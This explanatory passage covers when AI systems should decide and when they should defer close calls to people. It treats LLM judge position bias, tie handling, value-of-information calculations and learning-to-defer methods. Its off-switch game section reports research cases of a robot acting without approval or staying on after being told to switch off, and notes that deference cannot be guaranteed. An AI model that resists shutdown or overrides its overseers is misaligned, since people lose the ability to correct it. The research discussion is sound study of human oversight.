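Gondara and colleagues use a simple model to help explain when swapping the order of two answers flips a judge's verdict. The verdict is the sum of *q*, the judge's preference for one answer over the other, and *b*, its preference for whichever comes first. A positive total means the first answer wins. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of *q* but leaves *b* unchanged. If *q* is 1 and *b* is 0.3, the total is 1.3 in one order and −0.7 in the other, so the same answer wins both times. If *q* is only 0.1, the totals are 0.4 and 0.2, so whichever answer comes first wins. In this model, a verdict flips when the judge's preference for a position is stronger than its preference for an answer.

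Flips should therefore become more common as the gap in quality shrinks. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 650 questions and six answers to each. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, a single model wrote all six, so they were much closer in quality. Thirteen judges compared every pair in both orders and could also declare a tie. The share of inconsistent results roughly tripled for most judges, rising from 7% to 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, and from 14% to 44% for the chat version of GPT-5.

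People showed the same pattern. Different graduate students judged the two orders of each pair, and their results conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. These figures include both ordinary disagreement between students and any effect of order, so they do not measure position bias alone.

The link is weaker for individual pairs. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) examined whether a model judged pairs of research papers more consistently when their review scores were further apart. It did, but the effect was weak.

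Under the simple model, this may be because flips also depend on how biased the judge is. An unbiased judge might never flip, even on a perfect tie, while a very biased one will flip on pairs that are not close. Bias varies widely between judges. On one collection of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 142 order-dependent verdicts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 908 by Claude Haiku 4.5, which nearly always favoured the second summary. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured the first answer on average. A team that counts flips to find close calls would therefore get very different lists from different judges. Averaging the two verdicts on a numerical scale would work better, because *b* cancels out and leaves *q* as an estimate of the margin.

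Position matters even when a judge sees only one answer. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave models a list of possible scores with a description of each. Changing only the order of the list changed which answer came top on 15–41% of prompts. Some models favoured scores near the start of the list and others favoured those near the end. A system that ranks job applicants by scoring them one at a time could have the same problem, and swapping the order of the applicants would not reveal it.

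### When a judge may declare a tie

Designers could let the judge declare a tie and send those cases to a person. The easiest way to test whether a judge recognises ties is to show it the same answer twice. Gondara and colleagues did this 4,000 times with each of three models. Two of them declared a tie in 95.8% and 99.6% of cases, but the third, Nemotron, did so in only 42.3% and mostly favoured the first copy in the rest.

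Other judges declare too many ties, particularly when their instructions encourage it. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied instructions that tell a judge to ignore superficial features such as citations. They tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash on 100 pairs of answers. Both answers in each pair reached the same correct conclusion, but one left out or weakened a necessary step in the argument. Two human annotators agreed that the complete answer was better in 91 pairs.

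Under the strictest instructions, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer only 2% of the time, and the other two models did so 11–15% of the time. Almost all the other verdicts were ties. Milder instructions to put correctness first had a smaller effect, but Claude still declared a tie in at least one order on 42% of the pairs. People considered only about 12% of those pairs tied. The same models were still at least 93% accurate when one answer was plainly wrong, so a team that tested its judge only on obvious cases would not notice the problem.

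Zhao and colleagues conclude that a tie can mean that the answers are equivalent, that the difference is so slight that people also hesitate, or that the instructions stopped the judge from using a real difference. A reviewer would waste time on equivalent answers but could quickly settle ties caused by the instructions. The researchers recovered nearly all the lost verdicts by having the model first list what each answer contained, without the citations, and then compare the lists. This cost more than five times as much per comparison.

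### When the difficulty is moral

When a judge compares answers, one is often better, but a choice between two patients who need the same kidney may be hard even when all the facts are known. To study such choices, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (*Indecision Modeling*, 2020) gave 132 people 40 choices each between two imaginary patients, described only by age, alcohol consumption and number of dependants. People could answer "flip a coin" instead of choosing.

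Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave several language models, all from 2025 or earlier, the same option of flipping a coin in a set of 14 similar choices. People chose the coin fairly often across the whole set, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, but still much less than people did. The researchers also tried other wordings, including "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". These affected a few models somewhat, but indecision remained rare.

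The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) four open models on 3,960 of the choices that McElfresh and colleagues had collected. None of the four had expressed indecision before, but afterwards they did so in a substantial share of cases. However, they were often indecisive in different cases from the people. More than 60% of their indecisive answers came where the person had made a definite choice, and they gave a definite answer in more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin.

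This comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage. Each test case recorded one person's answer, but the models received only the descriptions of the patients, with nothing to identify who had answered. If one person would flip a coin over a pair and another would not, no model could match both. Dickerson and colleagues show that the models predict human indecision poorly, but part of the error probably comes from differences between people.

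Human indecision is also an unreliable sign of a close call. In a smaller study, McElfresh and colleagues let 62 people flip a coin instead of choosing between two patients, and made 60 others choose. The people who had to choose gave 17% of their votes to the less popular patients. If the first group flipped a coin only when two patients were equal, counting each flip as half a vote for each patient should give the less popular patients about 17% in that group too. It gives them 23%, and leaving out the flips gives them 11%.

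McElfresh and colleagues then fitted several explanations to the answers of the 106 people who used the coin at least once in the larger study. For 29 of them, the best-fitting explanation was that they flipped when the difference between the patients was small. For 22, it was that they flipped when both patients seemed deserving, and for 11, oddly, that they flipped when the difference was large. A general-purpose neural network fitted another 30 best, but this doesn't explain why they hesitated.

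Forced choices can mislead a system. In one example, two patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most flipped a coin when that was an option. A model trained only on the forced choices would learn that one extra drink a week is almost decisive, and would have no reason to treat the case as close.

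### Can a system tell why a choice is close?

Wang argues that entropy cannot identify a hard choice. If a system gives two options a probability of 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit whether the options are equal, the options are incommensurable, or the system does not know which is better. The argument also applies to a margin of zero, which shows that the system's support is evenly divided but not why. Wang doubts that most people can reliably distinguish incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty, so it would not be easy to train a system on examples that people had labelled "incommensurable".

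Wang instead proposes an ensemble of models that weigh the same objectives differently. As with the short program that compared job candidates under three weights, the system ranks one option above another only if every model does. If every model rates the options equal, the system treats them as equal. If the models' rankings differ, the system classes the choice as hard.

Suppose a programming agent scores two software designs out of 10, first for speed and then for ease of maintenance. Design A gets (8, 4) and design B gets (5, 7). The developers think any weight on speed from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable, with the rest going to maintenance. The table also includes an improved version of A that scores 0.3 more on both objectives.

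| Weight on speed | A (8, 4) | Improved A (8.3, 4.3) | B (5, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 5.8 |

A system that used only the middle weight would score A and B equally, and would then rank the improved A above B. The models in the ensemble rank A and B differently, and still do after the improvement, because B still scores higher when speed has a weight of 0.4. The ensemble therefore reproduces the result of the small-improvement test. A would have to gain more than 0.6 on both objectives before every model ranked it above B.

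Wang presents this as a concept and has not built it. One drawback is that the ensemble can recognise two designs as equal only if they have the same scores for both speed and maintenance, because designs with different scores cannot tie under two different weights. If the developers regard a fast design and an easily maintained one as exactly equal, the ensemble will still classify the choice as hard.

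As with the selection panel, the result also depends on which weights the developers allow. The same table could describe developers who believe that one weight is correct but do not know which. Wang insists that this would be uncertainty, not incommensurability. The ensemble cannot detect the difference, so its designers have to decide beforehand that each weight is acceptable in its own right, and not just a guess at the correct one.

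An ensemble of this kind could in principle work alongside retrained models. The developers could look for factual uncertainty by holding the weights fixed and retraining the model that predicts how fast each design will run. If the preferred design changes, a speed test might settle the matter. They could look for a conflict of values by holding the predictions fixed and varying the weights. If the preferred design changes in this case, a speed test would not help unless it changed the scores considerably, and the agent should ask someone with the authority to decide how much speed matters.

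## What a human review of a close call is worth

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky credited the physicist Edward Fredkin with a paradox: the closer two options are in value, the harder it is to choose between them and the less the choice matters. By that reasoning, a system that defers its closest calls to human reviewers gives them the hardest work and the least chance to do any good.

The paradox holds for options whose actual values are close. But a system has only estimates of those values, and two estimates can be equal when the actual values are far apart. Similarly, a medical study may find no statistically significant difference between two treatments, but *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* notes that this does not rule out a major difference in the wider population. To work out what a review is worth, a designer therefore needs to know both the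 expected difference between the options and how uncertain that estimate is.

### The value of knowing the answer

Suppose a shipping company's software chooses between two carriers, A and B, for each consignment. Let *D* be the amount of money, in pounds, that the company would save by using A instead of B, after counting delays and damage. The software estimates *D* as μ, and the standard deviation σ measures how far *D* typically lies from that estimate. Assume that *D* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

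If μ is positive, the software picks A. A reviewer who learned the exact value of *D* would change the choice only when *D* was negative, saving the company −*D* pounds. The value of review is the average saving over all cases, counting zero whenever the reviewer leaves the choice unchanged.

To calculate it, write *D* as μ + σ*z*, where *z* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *D* is negative whenever *z* is below −μ/σ. Over those cases, the −μ part of the saving contributes −μΦ(−μ/σ) and the −σ*z* part contributes σφ(μ/σ). Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that *z* is below *x*, and φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*. The argument works the same way in reverse when μ is negative, so the general formula is:

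value of perfect information = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

No real review can be worth more than this figure. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes the value of perfect information as an upper bound on the gain from any new information, and stresses that information has value only if it changes the decision. *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions* (Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023) traces the formula's standard form to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s, and notes that analysts have since applied this kind of calculation to health technology and environmental risks.

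Suppose a review takes a few minutes of staff time and costs £2.

| Expected difference μ | Uncertainty σ | Chance that review changes the choice | Average saving when it does | Value of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £10 | 50% | £7.98 | £3.99 |
| £10 | £10 | 16% | £5.25 | £0.83 |
| £20 | £10 | 2% | £3.73 | £0.08 |
| £0 | £1 | 50% | £0.80 | £0.40 |

Only the consignment in the top row is worth reviewing. The software estimates that the choice of carrier is just as close for the one in the bottom row, but those carriers probably differ so little that even a perfect answer is worth only 40p. Fredkin's paradox describes the bottom consignment well, but not the top one.

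In both rows, the software gives A a 50% chance of being the better carrier. Confidence therefore cannot show what a review is worth, even if the system is perfectly calibrated. Confidence depends only on the ratio of μ to σ, but the value of a review also depends on how many pounds are at stake. If two cases have the same confidence but σ is ten times larger in one, review is worth ten times as much there.

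A review can even be worth more when the margin is wider. If μ is £10 and σ is £20, perfect information is worth £3.96, almost as much as in the top row and ten times as much as in the bottom one. If a review costs £2, the deferral band should include expected differences of up to about £4.90 when σ is £10, and up to about £18 when σ is £20. When σ is below about £5, there should be no band, because reviewing even an exact tie is worth less than £2. A company that defers every consignment with a margin under £5 will waste money on predictable consignments and miss some unpredictable ones that are worth reviewing.

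The reasoning doesn't depend on the bell curve. It also applies to the breast scans, where a missed disease has a cost of 20 units and a needless recall a cost of 1. Certainty would reduce the expected cost to zero, so it is worth the expected cost of the better action now. That is 0.95 units at the tie between the two actions (a 4.8% probability of disease), 0.50 at a probability of 50% and 0.20 at 1%. Review is therefore worth most at the tie, and about half as much at 50%, where the system is least sure whether the woman is ill.

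### A reviewer who can be wrong

A reviewer at the shipping company can telephone a depot but will still not learn exactly how a delivery would go. Suppose the reviewer's reading of *D* has a random error with standard deviation τ, independent of the software's error. The best estimate then moves from μ towards the reviewer's reading by a fraction σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the distance between them, so it moves less when the reviewer is less reliable.

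Before the review, the standard deviation of this combined estimate is σ²/√(σ² + τ²). Substituting it for σ in the formula gives the value of an imperfect review. For a tie with a σ of £10, a perfect reviewer is worth £3.99, one with a τ of £10 about £2.80, and one with a τ of £30 about £1.30, which is less than the £2 fee. A review breaks even at a τ of about £17. A company can find its reviewers' τ only by measuring their accuracy on the kinds of cases it defers.

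These figures assume that the reviewer gives the software's estimate its proper weight. At an exact tie this makes no difference, because the software estimates no difference between the options. It does matter when μ, σ and τ are all £10. A reviewer who combines the software's estimate with the telephone call overturns 8% of the software's choices and improves the average outcome by £0.25. A reviewer who relies only on the call overturns 24% and makes the average outcome £0.20 worse, before the fee. Telling reviewers to ignore the software in order to prevent automation bias can therefore do harm outside the closest cases.

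The assumption that the software and the reviewer make errors independently also matters. If both work from the same outdated price list, they will make the same mistake, and the reviewer's agreement is no evidence that the software was right. A reviewer with a different source of information may be more useful than a better-trained one who relies on the same information as the software.

### When a machine has a reason to ask

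The same formula appears in research on how to keep AI systems under human control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what the person wants. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth *U* to the person, who knows this value, and switching off is worth 0.

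A rational person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better of its other two choices. This is the shipping calculation with *U* in place of *D*. When the robot's belief about *U* is normally distributed, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the incentive equals the variance σ² times the average slope of the person's response, minus |μ| times the probability that the person overrules the robot. The slope measures how quickly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with *U*. For a perfectly rational person, that chance jumps from 0 to 1 at *U* = 0. The first term is then σφ(μ/σ) and the probability of overruling is Φ(−|μ|/σ), which gives the formula above.

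If asking causes no delay or other loss, asking a rational person therefore never does worse on average than acting alone. It does strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with Rob, an AI assistant that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Neth (2025) works through two versions of the example in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. In the first, Rob thinks the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and asking is worth 18, because Alice would approve 60% of the time and gain 30 on average when she did. In the second, the range is −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average and asking is worth 40.5, so asking still helps, but only by 0.5.

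#### What happens when people make mistakes

Now suppose that Alice sometimes gives the wrong answer, or Rob mishears her. Neth calculates that in the second version, an error rate of just over 1.2% makes booking without asking the better choice. The limit is this low because a mistaken refusal makes Alice miss a hotel she would have liked very much, while a correct one only spares her a mildly unpleasant stay. The same calculation gives a limit of about 31% for the first version, so when a call is close, people can make many more mistakes before asking them becomes harmful.

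Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern with a different kind of error. They modelled a person who errs often when little is at stake and rarely when a lot is. If the robot leans towards acting and is fairly sure of itself, it may do better not to ask a sufficiently erratic person. For example, they say a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. But when μ is exactly zero, waiting is optimal however erratic the person is, because a robot with no preference loses nothing by asking, apart from the time and effort involved, which the model leaves out.

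Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, argue that neither the normal distribution nor this pattern of errors is a natural assumption. They replace both with quantities a designer could try to estimate directly: how likely the action is to be good, how much it helps or harms on average, and how often the person decides correctly in each case. For a robot that would otherwise act, asking is worthwhile if the harm the person prevents is greater than the benefit they block by mistake. In the second hotel example, a perfect reviewer would prevent an average harm of 0.5 (a 10% chance of losing 5), while the benefit at risk is 40.5 (a 90% chance of gaining 45). This comparison is more useful in practice than the bell curve, because an organisation can count how many good and bad decisions its reviewers overturn.

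Neth also separates deferring from learning. A robot that defers must carry out the person's answer, while one that only learns from it can still choose for itself. At an error rate of 2%, Rob would still expect the booking to be worth about 2.8 to Alice after hearing her say no, so it would book anyway if her answer were not binding. A binding answer makes Rob worse off here, but free information does not. The two shipping reviewers differed in the same way, since one combined the evidence and the other replaced it.

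The conclusion that Rob should sometimes overrule Alice is only as reliable as Rob's initial beliefs. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, show that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that infers their underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. They also examine how its performance suffers when its model of the person is wrong, and suggest that robots should sometimes disobey but err on the side of obedience. The wider theory behind the game is called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) starts from the same worry, that the first version of an advanced system may well contain errors and people need to be able to correct it anyway.

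Overconfidence has the same effect in the shipping example. If σ is really £10 but the software puts it at £2, it will value the review of a tie at £0.80 instead of £3.99, and will not ask for one. A system therefore does not send for human review the cases in which it most underestimates its own uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that a robot that overestimates its uncertainty asks for approval too often to be much use.

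#### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the person knows everything that matters. Reviewers seldom do. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

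| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives the pair an average payoff of 1. That rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So it can be better not to ask even a perfectly rational user.

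But the assistant could tell the user which code it has. The user would then run the code only in the two combinations with a positive payoff, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. Partial improvements are less reliable. In some cases, giving the person more information, or allowing a limited message, gives the machine less reason to defer. A reviewer who sees only "Approve this action?" is in the same position as the uninformed user, and showing them the evidence behind the question would fix this.

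The game also assumes that asking has no downside and happens only once. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* drops these assumptions one at a time. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be safe but practically useless, so a robot that accounts for the downside of asking will sometimes act without approval. When the game lasts 100 rounds, a robot may stay on even after the person rejects its first proposal and orders it to switch off, because it might still have something better to propose. Adding a third answer, "wait", solves this by letting the person reject one proposal without rejecting all of them. Review screens that offer only "approve" and "reject" lack this option.

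Neth raises a more theoretical difficulty. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never hurts an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. But an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may rationally avoid information for fear that it will be misleading. Neth concludes that nobody can guarantee that an AI agent will defer, which matters a great deal if one unapproved action could be catastrophic. A shipping company only needs to know which consignments are worth a £2 review, and the formula is a reasonable guide to that as long as its inputs are reasonable.

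### Why looking longer pays slowly

A reviewer can reduce τ by spending more time on a case, but the closer the options are, the less each minute helps. Suppose each reading of the difference between two options has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging *n* independent readings reduces this to 1/√*n*. To pick the better option 95% of the time, the gap between the options must be 1.645 times the error in the average, so *n* must be (1.645/gap)². A gap of 0.1 takes about 271 readings. Halving the gap to 0.05 quadruples that to about 1,082 and halves the loss from choosing wrongly, so the benefit per reading falls to an eighth.

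Aiming for the same accuracy in every case is a mistake if readings carry any penalty. The last column of this table shows how many readings give the best result if the penalty is 0.001 per reading, the reviewer knows the size of the gap but not its direction, and the number of readings must be set in advance.

| Gap between the options | Readings for 95% accuracy | Most worthwhile number of readings |
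|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 27 |
| 0.2 | 68 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 271 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 1,082 | 0 |

As a choice gets harder, the best amount of effort rises at first and then drops sharply. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024) finds the same pattern in a model where the decision-maker can stop at any moment. As the signal weakens relative to the noise, accuracy falls steadily, while the best average thinking time rises and then falls. Moderately close calls therefore deserve the longest reviews, and the very closest deserve short ones or none.

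Reviewers usually don't know how close the options are when they start, but they learn more as they go. If twenty minutes of checking has not produced a clear winner, the options are probably close, and the next twenty minutes are worth less than the first. In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) model a decision-maker who does not know how much each option is worth and loses a fixed amount of value for each minute spent deciding. If the decision-maker's initial beliefs are accurate, quick decisions are more likely to be right than slow ones. In this model, a long review is a sign that the case was hard and the answer is less reliable, even though the review may look thorough.

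People spend longer on close choices, and some of that extra time is sensible. In *The allocation of time in decision-making*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009) asked people to make 27 choices between pairs of rewards available at different times, with real incentives. A model in which people allocate their time optimally, and so decide faster when the gap in value is large, explained 54% of the variation in average decision times. This supports the model's prediction that closer choices take longer, but it does not show that people stop deliberating at the right moment.

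Oud and colleagues (2016), in *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, tested that more directly. They found that people spent too long on choices between nearly equal rewards and too little on choices where more was at stake, even when they had incentives to do otherwise. People used their time better when the researchers cut them off for taking too long. This is stronger evidence of waste than long decision times alone, because it shows that the extra time had a better use. Neither experiment involved people checking a machine's decisions, but a reviewer with a queue of cases faces the same trade-off.

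A time limit is the obvious remedy. It also deals with a regress in Fredkin's paradox, since working out how long a choice deserves takes time as well. A reviewer who worked this out for every case could spend longer on that than on the case itself, but an organisation can do it once for thousands of similar cases and give its reviewers a limit.

### What the calculation omits

The formula needs a single number for how much better one option is than the other. When the difficulty is a conflict of values, there may be no such number. Depending on which of its three weights the selection panel uses, the programmer is 1.6 points behind the manager, level with the manager, or 1.6 points ahead. If all three weights are reasonable, there is no single correct one to find. A designer who treated them as equally likely guesses at a correct weight would value finding it at about half a point, so estimating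 σ from the disagreement among the weights would overstate the value of checking facts.

Some people are entitled to a review regardless of its average value. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to have a human intervene. A benefits office cannot refuse such a request because the expected improvement is 40p and the review costs £2. Even if the office included the value of a fair hearing in the calculation, refusing reviews whenever the total was too low would undermine the right.

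The formula also values each case separately, so it undervalues reviews that reveal an error common to many cases. Take 1,000 tied consignments with σ at £1. Each review is worth at most 40p and costs £2, so a company that judges each review on its own will do none. But if the same mistake about carrier A caused all the uncertainty, discovering it would be worth about £400. A single review might not reveal the mistake, but the company could check a hundred consignments for £200 and still gain overall if that exposed it. Some of those checks should fall outside the deferral band, because a shared error can also make the software wrong about cases it scores as clear-cut.

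## Rules for deciding which cases go to a person

A company can't manually calculate the value of reviewing each consignment, so its software needs a rule for when to decide and when to defer to a person. Many of these rules build on one that C. K. Chow published in 1970.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and deferring a case to a person has a loss of *c*. Let *m* be the probability the system gives to its best answer. That answer will be wrong with probability 1 − *m*, so the expected loss from answering is 1 − *m*. The system should therefore defer when 1 − *m* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *m* is below 1 − *c*. If the loss from deferring is a tenth of the loss from an error, the system should defer whenever *m* is below 90%.

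With two options, this produces a deferral band. If *c* is 0.2, the system answers "disease" when the probability of disease is above 80%, answers "no disease" when it is below 20%, and defers everything in between. The band disappears once *c* is above 0.5, because the more probable of two answers always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter outside the band from 20% to 80%, since 88% and 96% lead to the same answer. It replaces the probability with two ordinary classifiers, one that answers "disease" above 20% and one that does so above 80%. The system uses their answer if they agree and defers to a person if they don't. This helps when a model ranks cases well but its probabilities are unreliable.

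Chow's rule uses only the probability of the best answer, so it doesn't detect whether the second-best is close. It treats a patient whose diagnoses have probabilities of 50%, 48% and 2% the same as one with a leading diagnosis at 50% and five others at 10% each. The system is equally likely to be wrong about both patients. But a single test that separates the two leading diagnoses would nearly settle the first case, so a reviewer may find it much easier, and a fixed *c* cannot reflect that difference.

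When the two errors do different amounts of harm, the expected loss of the better action replaces 1 − *m*. For the breast scans, where a missed disease is a loss of 20 units and a needless recall a loss of 1, the expected loss is the smaller of 20*p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of disease. If deferring is a loss of 0.5 units, the system should defer scans with *p* between 2.5% and 50%. The tie at 4.8% is inside this range but very near its lower end.

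### Ambiguous and novel cases

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguous cases from novel ones, and the two need different checks. Ambiguity arises when patients with the same recorded features have different diseases, often because the file lacks the feature that would distinguish them. It also arises when the model is too simple, such as when it draws a straight line between two groups that only a curve would separate. More training data of the same kind would fix neither problem. A reviewer could fix the first by ordering another test and might fix the second just by looking at the same data.

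A case may be novel because a sensor has broken, conditions have changed or someone has designed the input to fool the model. A search for near-ties can miss these cases because models extrapolate beyond their training data. Suppose a model calculates the probability of disease from one measurement, *x*, as 1/(1 + e^−*x*). In the training data, *x* ranged from −3 to 3, which gives probabilities from 5% to 95%. If a faulty sensor reports an *x* of 10, the model gives a probability of 99.995%, so the search doesn't flag the case even though the model had no training data near that value.

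To catch such a case, the system needs a separate check that measures how much an input resembles the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues describe checks that run before the model makes a prediction. These work with any model, but they cannot learn from the model's mistakes and typically detect only novel inputs. Checks that use the model's output can detect ambiguous inputs, but they are only as good as the model's measure of confidence. Developers can also build prediction and rejection into a single model and train them together, which may work better but takes more expertise. Chow's rule works only when the model's probabilities can be trusted, so a system that may receive data from broken sensors should also have a novelty check.

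### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Chow's *c* doesn't depend on who reviews the case or how hard it is. In practice, a deferred case takes the reviewer's time, and the reviewer may still get it wrong. If the probability of a reviewer error is *r*, deferring has an expected loss of *r* + *c*. The system should defer only when its own error probability, 1 − *m*, is greater than *r* + *c*.

Suppose the system gives 55% to one answer and 45% to the other, so its error probability is 0.45. Each review carries a penalty of 0.10. The last column of the table assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to make a mistake on every case.

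| Reviewer's error | Expected cost of deferring | Defer the 55/45 case? | Confidence below which to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | Yes | 90% |
| 20% | 0.30 | Yes | 70% |
| 40% | 0.50 | No | None, with two options |

The reviewer who errs 40% of the time is only 5 percentage points more accurate than the system, which is not worth a fee of 10. The review would break even if the reviewer's error rate were 35%. Combining the two opinions would not help. If their errors are independent, a reviewer who is right 60% of the time should outweigh a system that is 55% sure, so the combined answer is always the reviewer's.

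The reviewer's error rate has to come from close calls, because an average over all cases can be misleading. For example, a reviewer who makes mistakes in 1% of 900 easy cases and 40% of 100 close ones makes 49 errors in 1,000 cases, or about 5%. A designer who put 5% into the rule would defer the 55/45 case and expect to save 0.30 units, but would actually lose 0.05 units on each such case. This loss would not be visible in the reviewer's overall error rate.

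*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states that, in general, when predicting a quantity, where errors can be large or small, consulting an expert is worthwhile if the expected reduction in loss is greater than the fee. The paper also distinguishes asking an expert from adopting the answer unchanged, which was the difference between the two shipping reviewers.

### Learning the rule from past decisions

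Reviewers also make more errors on some close calls than on others. One radiologist may read mammograms of dense breasts well but overlook tiny calcium deposits, while another does the reverse. Learning to defer is a method that uses records of what people decided to train the rule for handing cases to a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces the method to papers by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

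Training adds up penalties over past cases. A case the system would keep adds 1 if the system's answer is wrong. A case it would defer adds *c*, the penalty for deferring, plus another 1 if the person's recorded answer is wrong. Training then adjusts both the predictor and the deferral rule to reduce the total. This lets the predictor do badly on cases that people handle well in order to improve on the others.

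The resulting rule may keep the closest calls and defer easier ones. Suppose there are two types of case and a review costs 0.10:

| Type of case | System's error | Reviewer's error | Net benefit of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very close | 45% | 40% | −0.05 |
| Less close | 30% | 5% | +0.15 |

A rule based only on the system's confidence would send the closest cases to a person first. If human review improves those decisions only slightly but improves others a great deal, a system trained with learning to defer can send people those other cases instead.

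An organisation that has bought a finished model usually can't retrain it. The two-stage version of the method, which *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) develops further, keeps the predictor fixed and learns only the deferral rule. This is more practical, but the predictor can no longer specialise. Training both parts together is also hard computationally, and Muric and Minton cite a 2023 proof that finding the best pair of a linear classifier and a deferral rule is NP-hard in general. This means no known method is both exact and fast for all large problems, so developers rely on approximations.

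Some systems learn when to abstain, which can look like learning when a person would decide better. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a text classifier to output "yes", "no" or "to be determined". It labelled 82.6% of 44,597 test examples correctly and did slightly worse on the undecided class than on the other two. The training labels recorded whether the evidence in a text was sufficient, but not whether a reviewer would have done any better with it, so the model's output doesn't show which undecided cases are worth a person's time.

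#### What the records must contain

Learning to defer requires three things for each training case: the information the system had, the person's decision and the right answer. Many organisations have only the first two. For example, a lender never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. When two options are on a par, there is no right answer to record, and a model trained on the reviewers' choices would learn only which option they tend to pick. The records may also contain the reviewers' biases, which training can build into the hand-over rule.

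Researchers often make up for the shortage of records by simulating reviewers. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used a set of small photographs that many people had labelled. The researchers pooled the labels into three groups, treated each group as one expert and added noise so that each expert knew some types of object better than others. Their method learned to send pictures to the more suitable expert, but real reviewers may differ in ways that are much harder to learn than the clear specialities the researchers designed into the data.

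#### How a learned rule goes wrong

Once a system is in use, it may receive human answers only for the cases it defers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies this problem in a system that keeps learning and whose deferred cases wait in a queue for an answer. If the system stops deferring a certain type of scan because reviewers used to read it badly, it will never receive the answers that would show they have improved. An organisation can prevent this by deferring a few of those scans at random, even though it expects some of those reviews to be wasteful.

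Reviewers also get tired, learn, leave and are replaced. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts whose performance changes over time, and cites research on fatigue in drivers of partly automated cars. A hospital that trained its rule on the work of rested radiologists could send the same radiologists too many cases at the end of a night shift.

When there are several experts, training can also produce a rule that sends nearly all cases to a few of them, a problem that *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* tries to correct. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists further risks: over-reliance on imperfect experts, error rates that differ between groups of people, and confusion about who is accountable. Better average accuracy can hide all of these problems, so anyone adopting a learned rule should check its results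 separately for each reviewer and each group.

### Setting the band when reviewers are scarce

So far, the system has deferred every case worth the fee, but there are usually too few reviewers for that. Muric and Minton consider a system with a lower and an upper threshold and a fixed number of reviews. In a case with probability *p*, a perfect reviewer prevents min(*p*, 1 − *p*) errors on average, so the organisation should start with the cases nearest 50% and widen the band between the thresholds until it runs out of reviews.

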